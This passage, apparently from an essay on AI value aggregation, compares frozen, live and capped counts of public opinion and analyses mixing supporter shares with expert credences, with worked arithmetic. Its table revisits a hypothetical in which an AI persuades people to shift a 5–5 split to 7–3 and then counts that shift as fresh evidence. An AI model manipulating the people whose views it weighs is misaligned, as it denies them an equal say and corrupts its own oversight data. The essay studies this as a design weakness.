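The frozen census does worst in the society that improves and best in the one that gets worse, where it might protect animals from a government that spent 30 years spreading contempt for them. If both futures are equally likely, all four methods give A an average weight of 0.40, because the two societies are mirror images. The capped count varies least, which may appeal to designers who don't know which way opinion will move. Those who expect progress should prefer the live count. History seems to support their expectation, but people who judge the past by present standards will tend to see progress whichever way opinion has moved.

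Anyone who defends distribution-tracking weights purely as a fair procedure also has trouble with the word "worse". On that view, A's weight should fall to 0.20 when its support does. To call the fall a mistake, they need a moral standard other than current opinion. They can still object if the AI manipulated people, since manipulation denies people an equal say. But the frozen census also denies an equal say to everyone who grew up after the count.

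### Mixing shares with credences

A designer who sees merit in both readings of a weight could combine them:

weight = *k* × share of supporters + (1 − *k*) × credence

Here *k* is a number between 0 and 1. If *k* is 0.5, a campaign that shifts opinion by ten percentage points moves the weight by only five, if the credence stays the same. A biased expert who raises the credence by 0.03 raises the weight by 0.015. A mix also gives the public some influence if the designers' starting credences are absurd, and partly protects the weight from propaganda if the public has been misled.

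The dilution depends on the two parts failing separately. In the earlier example, an AI converted two of ten people, which changed the split from 5–5 to 7–3.

| | A's share | Credence in A | Mixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI persuades anyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Afterwards, if the AI corrects for its influence | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Afterwards, if it treats the new split as fresh evidence | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

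If the AI makes the mistake in the last row, the mix is more vulnerable to persuasion than a plain headcount. A manipulator can also choose whichever is easier, faking survey responses or lobbying the experts who set the credences.

Mixing can make exaggeration worse too. Under a plain headcount, someone who wants A to have a weight of 0.6 would be content with an average report of 0.6. But if the credence in A is 0.3, and the average report and the credence each count for half, the average report must be 0.9 to give A that weight. She then has a reason to exaggerate even when the average report matches her view. Whoever picks *k* may also decide the outcome. With a share of 0.7 and a credence of 0.2, A's weight is 0.45 when *k* is 0.5 and 0.55 when *k* is 0.7, which reverses the AI's choice if the stakes are equal.

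A mixed weight is also hard to justify to the people it affects, because it gives them less than an equal say and isn't the AI's best estimate of what is true. Designers could instead keep the share and the credence separate and use each to check the other. If A's share jumped from 0.5 to 0.7 while the credence stayed at 0.5, a review panel would look into why people had changed their minds before letting the weights follow. People might have been manipulated, or they might have understood something that the AI had missed.
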